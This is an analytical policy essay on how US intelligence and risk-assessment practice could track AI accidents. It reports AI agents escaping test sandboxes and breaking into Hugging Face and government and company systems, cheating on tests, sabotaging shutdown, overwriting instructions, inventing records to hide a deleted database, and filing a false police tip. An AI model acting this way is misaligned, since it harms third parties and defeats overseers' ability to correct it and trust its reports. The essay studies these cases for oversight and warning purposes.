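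There is some experimental evidence for this. In controlled demonstrations, researchers gave models broad goals and opportunities to act against instructions, and some models manipulated the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings, spelled out a goal in the prompt or encouraged scheming by their design. They add that showing a model can behave this way does not show that it is likely to do so unprompted in real use. The experiments are mostly evidence about capability, while the formula's intent score requires evidence of how often models behave this way without such setups.

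For a threat analyst trying to predict behaviour, a system may have intent in the relevant sense if it chooses actions because they lead towards some outcome and tries another route when something blocks it. Anthropic's models did this when they worked around restrictions to reach data. A court deciding whom to blame would need more. A sceptic could object that software has no intentions, since DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" and nobody has shown that a language model has either. But analysts can't observe a terrorist's state of mind, so they infer it from what he says, buys and has done before.

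The greater difficulty is that an objective need not be hostile. In the lexicon, an adversary's intent is a wish or plan to carry out a certain kind of attack or to hit a certain kind of target. The model that filed the visa applications had the objective of completing a form. An analyst who scores that as hostile intent misdescribes what happened, but scoring it as harmless makes the threat zero again.

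It is also unclear whose intent the analyst would be measuring. A criminal group usually has leaders and a plan, whereas a single model may run in thousands of copies with different instructions. The analyst could at best measure the share of tasks in which each version's copies overstep their limits during ordinary use, which is a failure rate rather than intent. Tests alone couldn't measure that rate reliably because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, some models recognise when they are being evaluated.

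Treating AI systems as actors would bring disobedient agents into the assessment, but it would still leave out many accidents. In the earlier example of a cascading failure, an agent misread a stock figure and other systems, working correctly, acted on the mistake. None of them was pursuing anything it shouldn't have been, so the assessment would still miss the failure.

### Replacing intent with a failure rate

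Using a failure rate follows the lexicon's rule for hazards and returns the formula to its use in flood engineering. The analyst needs to define a serious failure, count such failures, and count the deployment-years or tasks over which they occurred. A list of incidents supplies only the failures, and ten failures might be alarming for an agent with 100 users but reassuring for one with 100 million.

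A short record makes the estimate very uncertain. Suppose the hospitals' figure of one failure per 1,000 deployment-years comes from a single failure observed over 1,000 deployment-years. If failures are independent and the rate is constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 failures per 1,000 deployment-years, which gives an expected annual loss of about $250,000 to $56 million. That range is too wide to set a precise budget, but it is still better than an estimate of zero, which a single observed failure rules out.

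Analysts of natural hazards face this kind of uncertainty too. The National Research Council reports that even mature assessments are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. A river may have only 50 to 100 years of measurements when planners want to estimate a once-in-1,000-years flood, so analysts add data from similar rivers and look for traces of ancient floods in the landscape. An AI analyst could similarly add data from comparable agents at other companies and supplement the count of actual failures with near-misses.

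Officials can sometimes make a decision without knowing the rate. DHS describes break-even analysis, which calculates how likely an event would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. Suppose that better backups across the hospitals would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance that a serious failure goes uncontained from 0.5 to 0.1, saving an average of $40 million per failure. The backups would be worth buying if the agents caused more than one serious failure every 20 years, so officials would only have to judge whether the true rate was above that figure.

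The failure-rate method also has weaknesses. A company may replace its model every few months, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to how often the new one will fail. Flood engineers have a milder version of this problem when building work or climate change alters a river, because the river is changed but not replaced.

An average rate can also hide failures that happen together. In the hospital example, the agents might fail separately, with one failure every five years on average. Or they might share a fault that causes all 200 to fail at once, but only once in 1,000 years. Both cases have an average of 0.2 failures and an expected loss of $10 million a year. But in the second case, a single event would cause a loss of about $10 billion, with half the failures uncontained. A national assessment should give this difference a lot of weight.

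A single rate also misses accidents that no individual component causes. The Federation of American Scientists discusses normal accident theory, which holds that some accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and spread problems faster than operators can contain them. Several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine into a disaster. Testing each agent separately would miss these combinations, so the analyst would also need data on how the agents affect one another.

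Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that failure-rate methods suit earthquakes and machines but not people, who adapt by reasoning about their opponents' plans. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may not work. He carries out the one in the middle, so the ranking itself prevents the attacks that the experts thought most likely.

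This objection is weaker for AI accidents than for terrorism, because an AI agent doesn't normally consult risk assessments. It still has some force, because an agent that meets a barrier may look for a way round it. Suppose half of an agent's failures involve passwords that staff left in a shared file. Removing the file might halve the failures, or reduce them by much less if the agent finds the passwords somewhere else. Analysts would have to measure the failure rate again after every important change to the defences.

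### Judging by capability alone

An analyst could also drop intent and score only what a system is able to do. This is defensible in ordinary intelligence work, because a rival's intentions can change overnight but an army takes years to build. It also avoids the argument about whether software can want anything.

Much of the data is easier to obtain than a failure rate, because developers already test what their models can do. The analyst would also need to know what each agent has access to. A model that can write malicious code is more dangerous if it also has an internet connection and an administrator's password. However, outsiders can't easily check what developers report. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies and states sometimes exaggerate their systems' capabilities to attract investors or deter rivals, and sometimes hide them.

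The main problem is that capability doesn't indicate how often anything will go wrong. Suppose the hospital agent has a capability of 0.9, because it could almost certainly shut down a chain's computers if it tried. If the analyst uses that number as the annual threat from each deployment, the formula predicts 180 events a year from the 200 agents and an expected loss of $9 billion, which is 900 times the true figure in the example. Dropping intent from the criminal group's score only doubles its expected loss, to $20 million. The agents would move from the bottom of the list to the top, far above everything else.

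On this basis every hospital surgeon would also be a serious threat, since surgeons have knives, skill and unconscious patients.

Capability scores can also understate the risk of an accident, because some accidents happen when a system isn't good enough for its job. A weak model may misread a stock figure that a stronger one would read correctly. An analyst who ranked the two by capability would put the stronger model first and overlook the one more likely to make this mistake.

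Capability is more useful for deciding which systems to examine. Assessors need a detailed estimate of the failure rate for an agent that controls a hospital's computers, but not for one that can't reach anything important. They can compare the risk from the agents they examine with the risk from the criminals only if they know those agents' failure rates.

### A calculation or a guide to thought

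Specialists criticised the three-factor formula long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that it ignores correlations among the factors, that the resulting risks can't simply be added together, and that the scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget. He also considers the numbers themselves subjective and ambiguous.

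Two invented sites illustrate the point about correlations. One has a 0.1 chance of failing to stop an attack and the other has a 0.9 chance, so their average vulnerability is 0.5. With 0.2 attacks a year, multiplying the averages gives 0.1 successful attacks a year. But attackers who always choose the weaker site will succeed 0.18 times a year, nearly twice as often. Multiplying the averages is correct for a random fault that strikes both sites equally.

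Brown and Cox show how this kind of error can lead to bad decisions. In their example, a terrorist can attempt plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using the standard method would expect plan B and protect only against that. But if the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A when it won't. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, fewer than the 576,000 saved by protecting against both.

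A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion in 2010. It judged that the simple product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism because the factors depend on one another. It found the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art. The committee's review also quotes a 1976 warning from Rasmussen that WASH-1400, an early risk study, had assumed that failures were basically random, which was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

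These criticisms apply most strongly to attacks, which are what security analysts mainly use the formula for. They apply less to AI accidents, because the usual reason for distrusting the formula is that enemies make deliberate choices, and most accidents involve no enemy. Some criticisms still hold. For instance, the factors can be correlated without an attacker, because a careless company may have both more failures and worse backups.

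Defenders of the formula present it as an approximation. Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox criticise, call the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". The committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable framework for breaking a risk into parts, but rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk. The Federation of American Scientists likewise describes the formula as a heuristic and "not a literal equation". According to the committee, FEMA cut the weight of threat in some grant calculations from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

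This is a fair answer to Cox, and it also removes the literal score of zero, since nobody has to multiply anything. But an analyst can still leave out accidents just as easily, because a guide to thought affects which questions they ask and in what order.

*Converging Risks*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, defines vulnerabilities as weaknesses that allow threats to manifest, and consequences as what happens when threats exploit those weaknesses. If "threat" means somebody with intent, a failure without an attacker doesn't count as a threat, a vulnerability or a consequence. The report discusses accidents at length, but mostly outside the formula.

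The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, uses looser definitions. Vulnerability includes places where systems are susceptible to failure, and consequence means what happens when failures occur, so an accident fits under both. But the booklet still defines threat as "who acts and why". An analyst who starts with threat and finds no actor may stop before considering the accident under vulnerability and consequence.

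The booklet also contains a better starting point. It recommends asking anyone who proposes a policy several questions, including what kind of risk they are worried about, and gives accidents, adversarial misuse and loss of control as examples. An analyst who began with that question would have accidents on the list before considering anyone's intent.

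## How collection and warning practice filter out accidents

To use a failure rate in place of intent, an analyst would need records of how often AI agents fail. A few American companies hold most of these records. Before a record could support a line in a national assessment, it would have to match a collection priority and clear the legal limits on information about Americans. Somebody would then ask who was responsible, and an analyst would have to turn the answer into a judgement that meets official standards. Whether the source is foreign matters more in these steps than one might expect, and intent matters less.

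### How agencies choose what to collect

US intelligence agencies can't watch everything, so they rank what they want to know in a list called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, calls it "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current rules for it in January 2021.

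Under the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads say what else they need. A senior expert on each topic settles competing requests and recommends a rank, and the Director approves the result. Every priority has a code, which agencies attach to their collection requests and plans for analysis. The priorities also guide budgets. The rules don't forbid work on a subject without a code, but a manager would probably struggle to defend that work when money was short.

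The directive's priorities cover "the most urgent and important national security issues", not only adversaries, and the Director can add one at any time if an issue emerges. Agencies don't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether AI failures are already on it. If they aren't, Jay Clayton could add them as Director, and it would also be natural for him to request the addition as AI czar.

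### Foreign intelligence and American companies

Agencies look for what their priorities list, while *Executive Order 12333* (1981, amended 2008) sets the general rules on what they may collect. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or of international terrorists. The "or" means that information about activities qualifies even without hostile intent. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down a port in Shanghai by mistake, a report on the failure would be foreign intelligence, but a report on the same failure by an American company's agent in Los Angeles normally wouldn't be.

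Counterintelligence, the other kind of intelligence the order defines, does require hostile activity, such as espionage or sabotage on behalf of a foreign power, organisation or person, and an AI agent that nobody instructed isn't working for any of these.

A third definition, of "national intelligence", is broader. It covers "any other matter bearing on" US national or homeland security, and the information can come from inside the country. A government lawyer could try to argue that this phrase covers domestic AI failures. But the definition begins with "all intelligence", so the information must already count as intelligence. Under the order, intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but it is arguable whether it includes anything else.

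The limits on collection are stricter. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same protection under the order as a citizen. Agencies may collect, keep or share information about them only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. All agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible. The NSA therefore couldn't tap a developer's servers to count how often its models misbehave, and few users would want it to, since the logs also contain their private conversations.

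The procedures must allow some exceptions, and three of them could cover information about an accident. Agencies may use public information, information that a company consents to share, and information they need to protect the safety of "any persons or organizations". The order mentions victims and hostages of terrorists only as examples of that last category. An agency could read a company's published account of a failure on the day it appeared, but it would still depend on the company to write one.

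The Director can also give "advisory tasking" to departments outside the intelligence community. He could ask NIST, for example, to gather figures on AI failures, though such tasking is closer to a request than an order.

### Attribution when nobody did it

When investigators learn of an intrusion, they try to establish who was behind it, which they call attribution. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* points out that this can mean identifying a machine, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, investigators study the techniques and any malware, trace the infrastructure, and combine what they find with analysis of the attacker's intent, including why the attacker chose that victim.

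A case from July 2026 shows that an intrusion can have no human operator to identify. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, it and OpenAI disclosed that the agent was OpenAI's own. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* sensibly put "attacker" in quotation marks. The machines involved included public file-sharing services, which the agent used to keep track of its work, but no person was at the keyboard. The responsible party was OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills and described their actions as unintended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

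For a threat analyst that more or less closes the case. OpenAI is a United States person, no foreign power took part, and there is no enemy whose next move needs predicting. The follow-up came from elsewhere. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and the company brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

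Closing a case this way can keep analysts from connecting it to later ones. Analysts who track hackers usually file intrusions by group, so each new intrusion adds to what they know about a group such as Volt Typhoon. An intrusion with no group behind it has no obvious file, so the tenth such intrusion could seem as isolated as the first.

The opposite mistake would be worse. If OpenAI hadn't recognised its own models, investigators would have seen an intruder that exploited a previously unknown flaw and carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, which looks like the work of a capable state. Asking why the intruder chose Hugging Face would have misled them further, because a spy has good reasons to break into a company that stores other people's AI models. The agents actually broke in because they were trying to solve a test exercise.

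### The standards for analysis

Once an analyst has something to write, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), doesn't require the subject to involve an adversary. The directive replaced a first version from 2007, and the Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the intelligence community's web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

Analysis has to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and in line with nine rules of tradecraft. Under those nine rules, analysts must:

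1. describe the quality of their sources;
2. explain uncertainty;
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgements;
4. consider alternative explanations;
5. be relevant to the reader;
6. argue clearly;
7. explain any change from earlier judgements;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The closest the directive comes to an enemy is a reminder that sources may be affected by "denial and deception".

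Several of the rules give analysts reason to cover accidents. Under the fourth, alternatives matter most when "low probability events could produce high-impact results", which describes a serious AI failure fairly well. The same rule applies to attribution. Since July 2026, an analyst examining an unexplained intrusion ought to consider a stray AI agent as a possible source, alongside China and Russia. Under the eighth, analysts shouldn't avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a short record of AI failures is a poor reason to leave them out of an assessment.

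The directive's terms for likelihood can also describe events that nobody intends. In the invented hospital example, each agent has one serious failure per 1,000 years of use. With 200 agents, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or 18 per cent, which an analyst would have to call "very unlikely" (5 to 20 per cent). With 2,000 agents, the chance is 86 per cent, or "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent).

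But Directive 203 governs how analysts write, while others choose the subjects, so an agency that publishes nothing on AI accidents breaks none of its rules. Under the rule on sources, analysts should identify "critical information gaps" and work with collectors and data providers to fill them. This is the nearest the directive comes to a duty to look, but it helps only if somebody has already asked for the analysis. The directive also exempts purely law-enforcement information, so it might not apply if the FBI handled an escaped AI agent as a crime.

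### Indications and warning

Unlike the rules for analysis, the method agencies use for warning, called indications and warning, is defined in terms of an adversary. Analysts list the signs that should precede a feared event and raise the alert as they appear. American agencies developed the method in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. An army that plans to invade has to move fuel, ammunition and field hospitals towards the border. Each movement could have an innocent explanation, but an analyst who sees several at once has reason to worry.

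The US military defines an indicator as information that "reflects the intention or capability of an adversary". An analyst who took this definition literally would have no indicators for an AI accident. The intelligence community's directive on warning adds a restriction to foreign intelligence in its title, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as "National Foreign Intelligence Warning System".

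*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, removes the adversary from a warning method that officials already know. Kelly had worked at the FBI and the National Security Council. The paper defines an indicator as a behaviour that could signal movement towards loss of control, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour. It draws on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two simulated crises. It covers only general-purpose AI, mostly language models and agents built on them, so it excludes a failure in specialised software for a power grid.

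Their seven indicators are below. The cases are theirs, although I have matched the fifth to its indicator.

| Indicator | Meaning | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to keep its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Models learned to target susceptible users, even when these were only 2 per cent of the total |
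| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | A coding assistant deleted a live database and invented over 4,000 user records to hide it |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond set limits | GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots |
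| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that training didn't expose | A game-playing agent ran to the usual place for the coin and ignored the coin |
| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors treat the GPT-4 case as deception. They write that all seven behaviours had already appeared, yet they don't label any of their cases as unauthorised resource acquisition, the indicator that became most important that summer. The evidence for drift is also weak. The ChatGPT study compared versions released a few months apart, which can show that a model changed but not that ordinary use made its safety training less effective.

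The authors then define a scale:

- **Level 0:** no signs in research, testing or use.
- **Level 1:** signs only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that the behaviour is growing more frequent or sophisticated.
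- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms.
- **Level 5:** controls have broken down, corrections don't work and the harm is on a national scale.

In February 2026 they took no formal position on which level the world had reached.

### The level after the summer's incidents

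The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) placed three sets of incidents at Level 2. The first was the Hugging Face intrusion. In the second, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. In the third, at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer declined.

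Level 2 looks too low by the February criteria. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which meets a condition for Level 3, and three in the British case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which meets one of the conditions for Level 4. It also treated the incidents as real-world events that shared an indicator across two companies, which is hard to distinguish from the "consistent patterns" of Level 3.

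Level 3 seems the best fit. Level 4 is probably too high, because its conditions may be cumulative and the incidents weren't widespread. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and here they could. A sceptic might even argue for Level 1, because every incident began as a test. A president who had to act on the scale would want firmer rules for assigning a level.

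The scale also counts incidents without adjusting for the number of agents in use, so the level could rise because there were more agents, even if each had become safer. It has no stated criteria for lowering the level.

Stix and colleagues argue that because loss of control has no agreed definition, officials may miss early signs of it and also raise false alarms over events that fall far short of it.

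### Who would collect the signs

Warning signs preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's technical report dates the first to May, when agents used an internal store of software packages to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage, and the intrusion followed that month. These signs would have been useful to a warning analyst, but they appeared inside one company, where an intelligence agency could hardly have seen them without consent. Access alone isn't enough either, since OpenAI's own staff had access to the evidence and the intrusion still happened.

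Anthropic's incidents took even longer to surface. The earliest dated from April, but the company identified them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. An analyst needs the total number of runs as well as the number of failures, and the public has both because Anthropic chose to review its runs and publish the results.

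Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues call for continuous monitoring after deployment, which in practice developers would have to run. The institute also intends to keep monitoring, but it depends on company disclosures that vary in detail. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly federal council at which AI laboratories and intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near-misses and new capabilities. Executive Order 12333 would allow this because the companies would be sharing by consent, but it wouldn't require them to disclose embarrassing information in their logs.

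On a literal reading, a report on the British tests counts as foreign intelligence because a foreign government ran them, but a report on the intrusion by OpenAI's agents does not, even though the agents actually reached another company's production database.

Stix and colleagues suggest focusing on where an agent works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, which may be easier information to collect. They think researchers understand too little about models' capabilities and tendencies to base preparedness on them. Officials could count the agents with access to hospital networks or power stations much as they count missiles. Hospitals and power companies would have to report the numbers but not hand over anybody's conversations.

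### Whether experiments predict behaviour in use

Most of the February cases come from experiments, so the early levels of the scale are useful only if experiments are a guide to real use. Some evidence suggests they are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites METR's finding that on its hardest tasks, at least one in six successes by leading models involved cheating. It adds that every leading model the UK institute tested cheated or tried to. Cheating this common is unlikely to disappear outside the laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

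After o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, and sabotage fell in some models but didn't disappear. Because the rate depends on how the instruction is worded, it can't predict how often sabotage would happen among millions of users who word their instructions differently.

Models that recognise a test may behave better or worse. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they recognised an evaluation, so tests may understate the problem. But Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, first reasoned that this would be a real attack on the real internet and "not okay", then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. The package ran on fifteen systems whose owners weren't involved in the test. Because models react differently, an analyst can't correct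 test results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Even the summer's real incidents took place in unusual conditions. According to the institute, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incidents are better evidence about how laboratories test their models than about the agents that customers use. But laboratories test every new model, so these conditions will recur.

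### Warnings about disease

American intelligence agencies already warn about disease outbreaks, which can occur without a hostile actor. The National Center for Medical Intelligence, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, follows outbreaks abroad, largely to protect US forces. Newsweek reported in 2020 that the centre had raised its alert for a coronavirus pandemic from "probable" to "imminent" on 25 February, 15 days before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The centre used a graded alert of the kind that warns of military crises. The key sign was sustained transmission between people outside China, which analysts could assess without judging anyone's intent.

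The comparison between pandemics and AI is imperfect. Doctors in most countries count cases, and analysts can compare a new pandemic with earlier ones. A virus also takes time to spread, whereas a faulty software update can reach every copy of an AI agent in an afternoon.

The more important difference is whether the danger starts abroad or at home. Medical intelligence deals with outbreaks abroad, which foreign governments sometimes conceal, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks cases at home. Intelligence agencies could treat a failing Chinese AI system like a foreign outbreak under the current definition of foreign intelligence. For an American system, they would first need a domestic body to count its failures.

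## AI failures of 2026 that had no attacker

Five well-documented AI failures in 2026 involved no attacker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during an outside test. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The developers have acknowledged all five. No outsider was steering the AI system in any of these cases, and nobody at the companies asked for what it did, although Gemini's testers had asked it to attack a fictional company.

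### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could hack. In each task, a model must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models were capable of.

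The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up on them. They got onto the internet, made contact with one another and searched other companies' systems for answers. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another were from the unsolved group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

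The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. From 13 to 19 July they worked on OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

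The agents gained nothing from most of this. Many had found the right flag days earlier by cheating, but some had read online that the published version of the test also checks whether a model used the intended weakness. In many cases, the agents kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and, according to the security firm Adversa AI, had already reported it to law enforcement when it first spoke with OpenAI around 20 July. OpenAI's first alert, on 19 July, concerned odd activity in its own systems, and staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Some staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports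 that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's account changed as the company learned more. Its first statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". By late August, OpenAI was attributing the main break-in to a research model that it had never intended to release. Outsiders have checked only part of the later account. METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. The public must rely mostly on OpenAI for what happened in May and June, when the trouble began.

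### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent that broke into the Australian portal had the much tamer job of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs that service.

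OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company's review found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

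OpenAI found the case only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to review billions of older training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the portal by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address where the public can report security flaws, and described the case as a "security vulnerability".

An AI agent had broken into a government system, but the email described a website flaw, so Services Australia began by investigating the flaw. Staff check the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the next few days establishing whether the flaw was real, confirmed it on 15 September, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. They didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned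 of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the breach on 24 September, the day the government made it public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI has since apologised. It says it had meant to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner.

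### Gemini and the company that wasn't fictional

AI developers hire the firm Irregular to test how well their models can hack. One of its tests measures whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains what went wrong. The staff invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain, and the test environment had internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

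In May, Gemini attacked real targets during a security test and got into protected systems at three companies. It stopped after identifying the companies as real, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

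Google has a reasonable case that Gemini was doing what the testers wanted and was wrong about where it was, much like a soldier on an exercise who doesn't know his ammunition is live. But Irregular says that the instructions told models where in the simulated network to find the target, and that a few went after the real domain anyway. Anthropic was harder on its own models in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, which attributes break-ins during its hacking tests to "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and to "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. The companies examined different models, so both may be right. Gemini intruded on three companies whatever the reason, but the reason matters for prevention, because a better test environment would fix a mistake about location but do little about recklessness.

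The case is also hard to count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents in Irregular's tests, and Irregular traces all of its customers' disclosures to the same issue in a single test scenario. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about a test in which OpenAI's models also had internet access by mistake and the target's name matched a real domain. A list arranged by developer would show four failures, but they share one fault, as in the invented example of hospital agents that all fail together. An analyst who treated them as independent would overestimate how many different things had gone wrong.

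Irregular told the developers in late July. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that it spoke then only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Irregular knew about all the cases but held back its own report until its customers had spoken, "out of respect for their respective processes". This is normal courtesy between a contractor and its clients, but it meant that the firm with the best view of the whole problem was the last to describe it.

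### A visa queue and a murder inquiry

Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic published its account the next day.

The same account described the Philadelphia case. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it opened a page about an unsolved homicide, then filled in and submitted the page's form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, which offered information about "someone matching the description" whom the writer claimed to have seen near the scene, although the page contained no description of a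 suspect.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It hadn't prohibited sending forms, so the instructions, read literally, allowed the tip, and one could argue that the model did as it was told. I doubt many people would accept that argument from a human temp who had invented a witness. No such list of prohibitions can be complete, which is a good reason for the agencies to count implicit policies too.

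The tip did little damage. It was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to AP's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic judges that all the behaviour in its October report had minimal real-world effect and was much less serious than the break-ins during its hacking tests. That seems fair for what actually happened, but the outcome depended partly on the spam marking. A more convincing tip could have diverted detectives from a real killing for some days. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

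### How long it took for anyone to hear

The dates of the five cases are below. The visa applications have two rows because the model filed them months apart. "Detected" means the day the developer first knew something was wrong, which for Google was the day Irregular told it.

| Case | Event | Detected | Victim informed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
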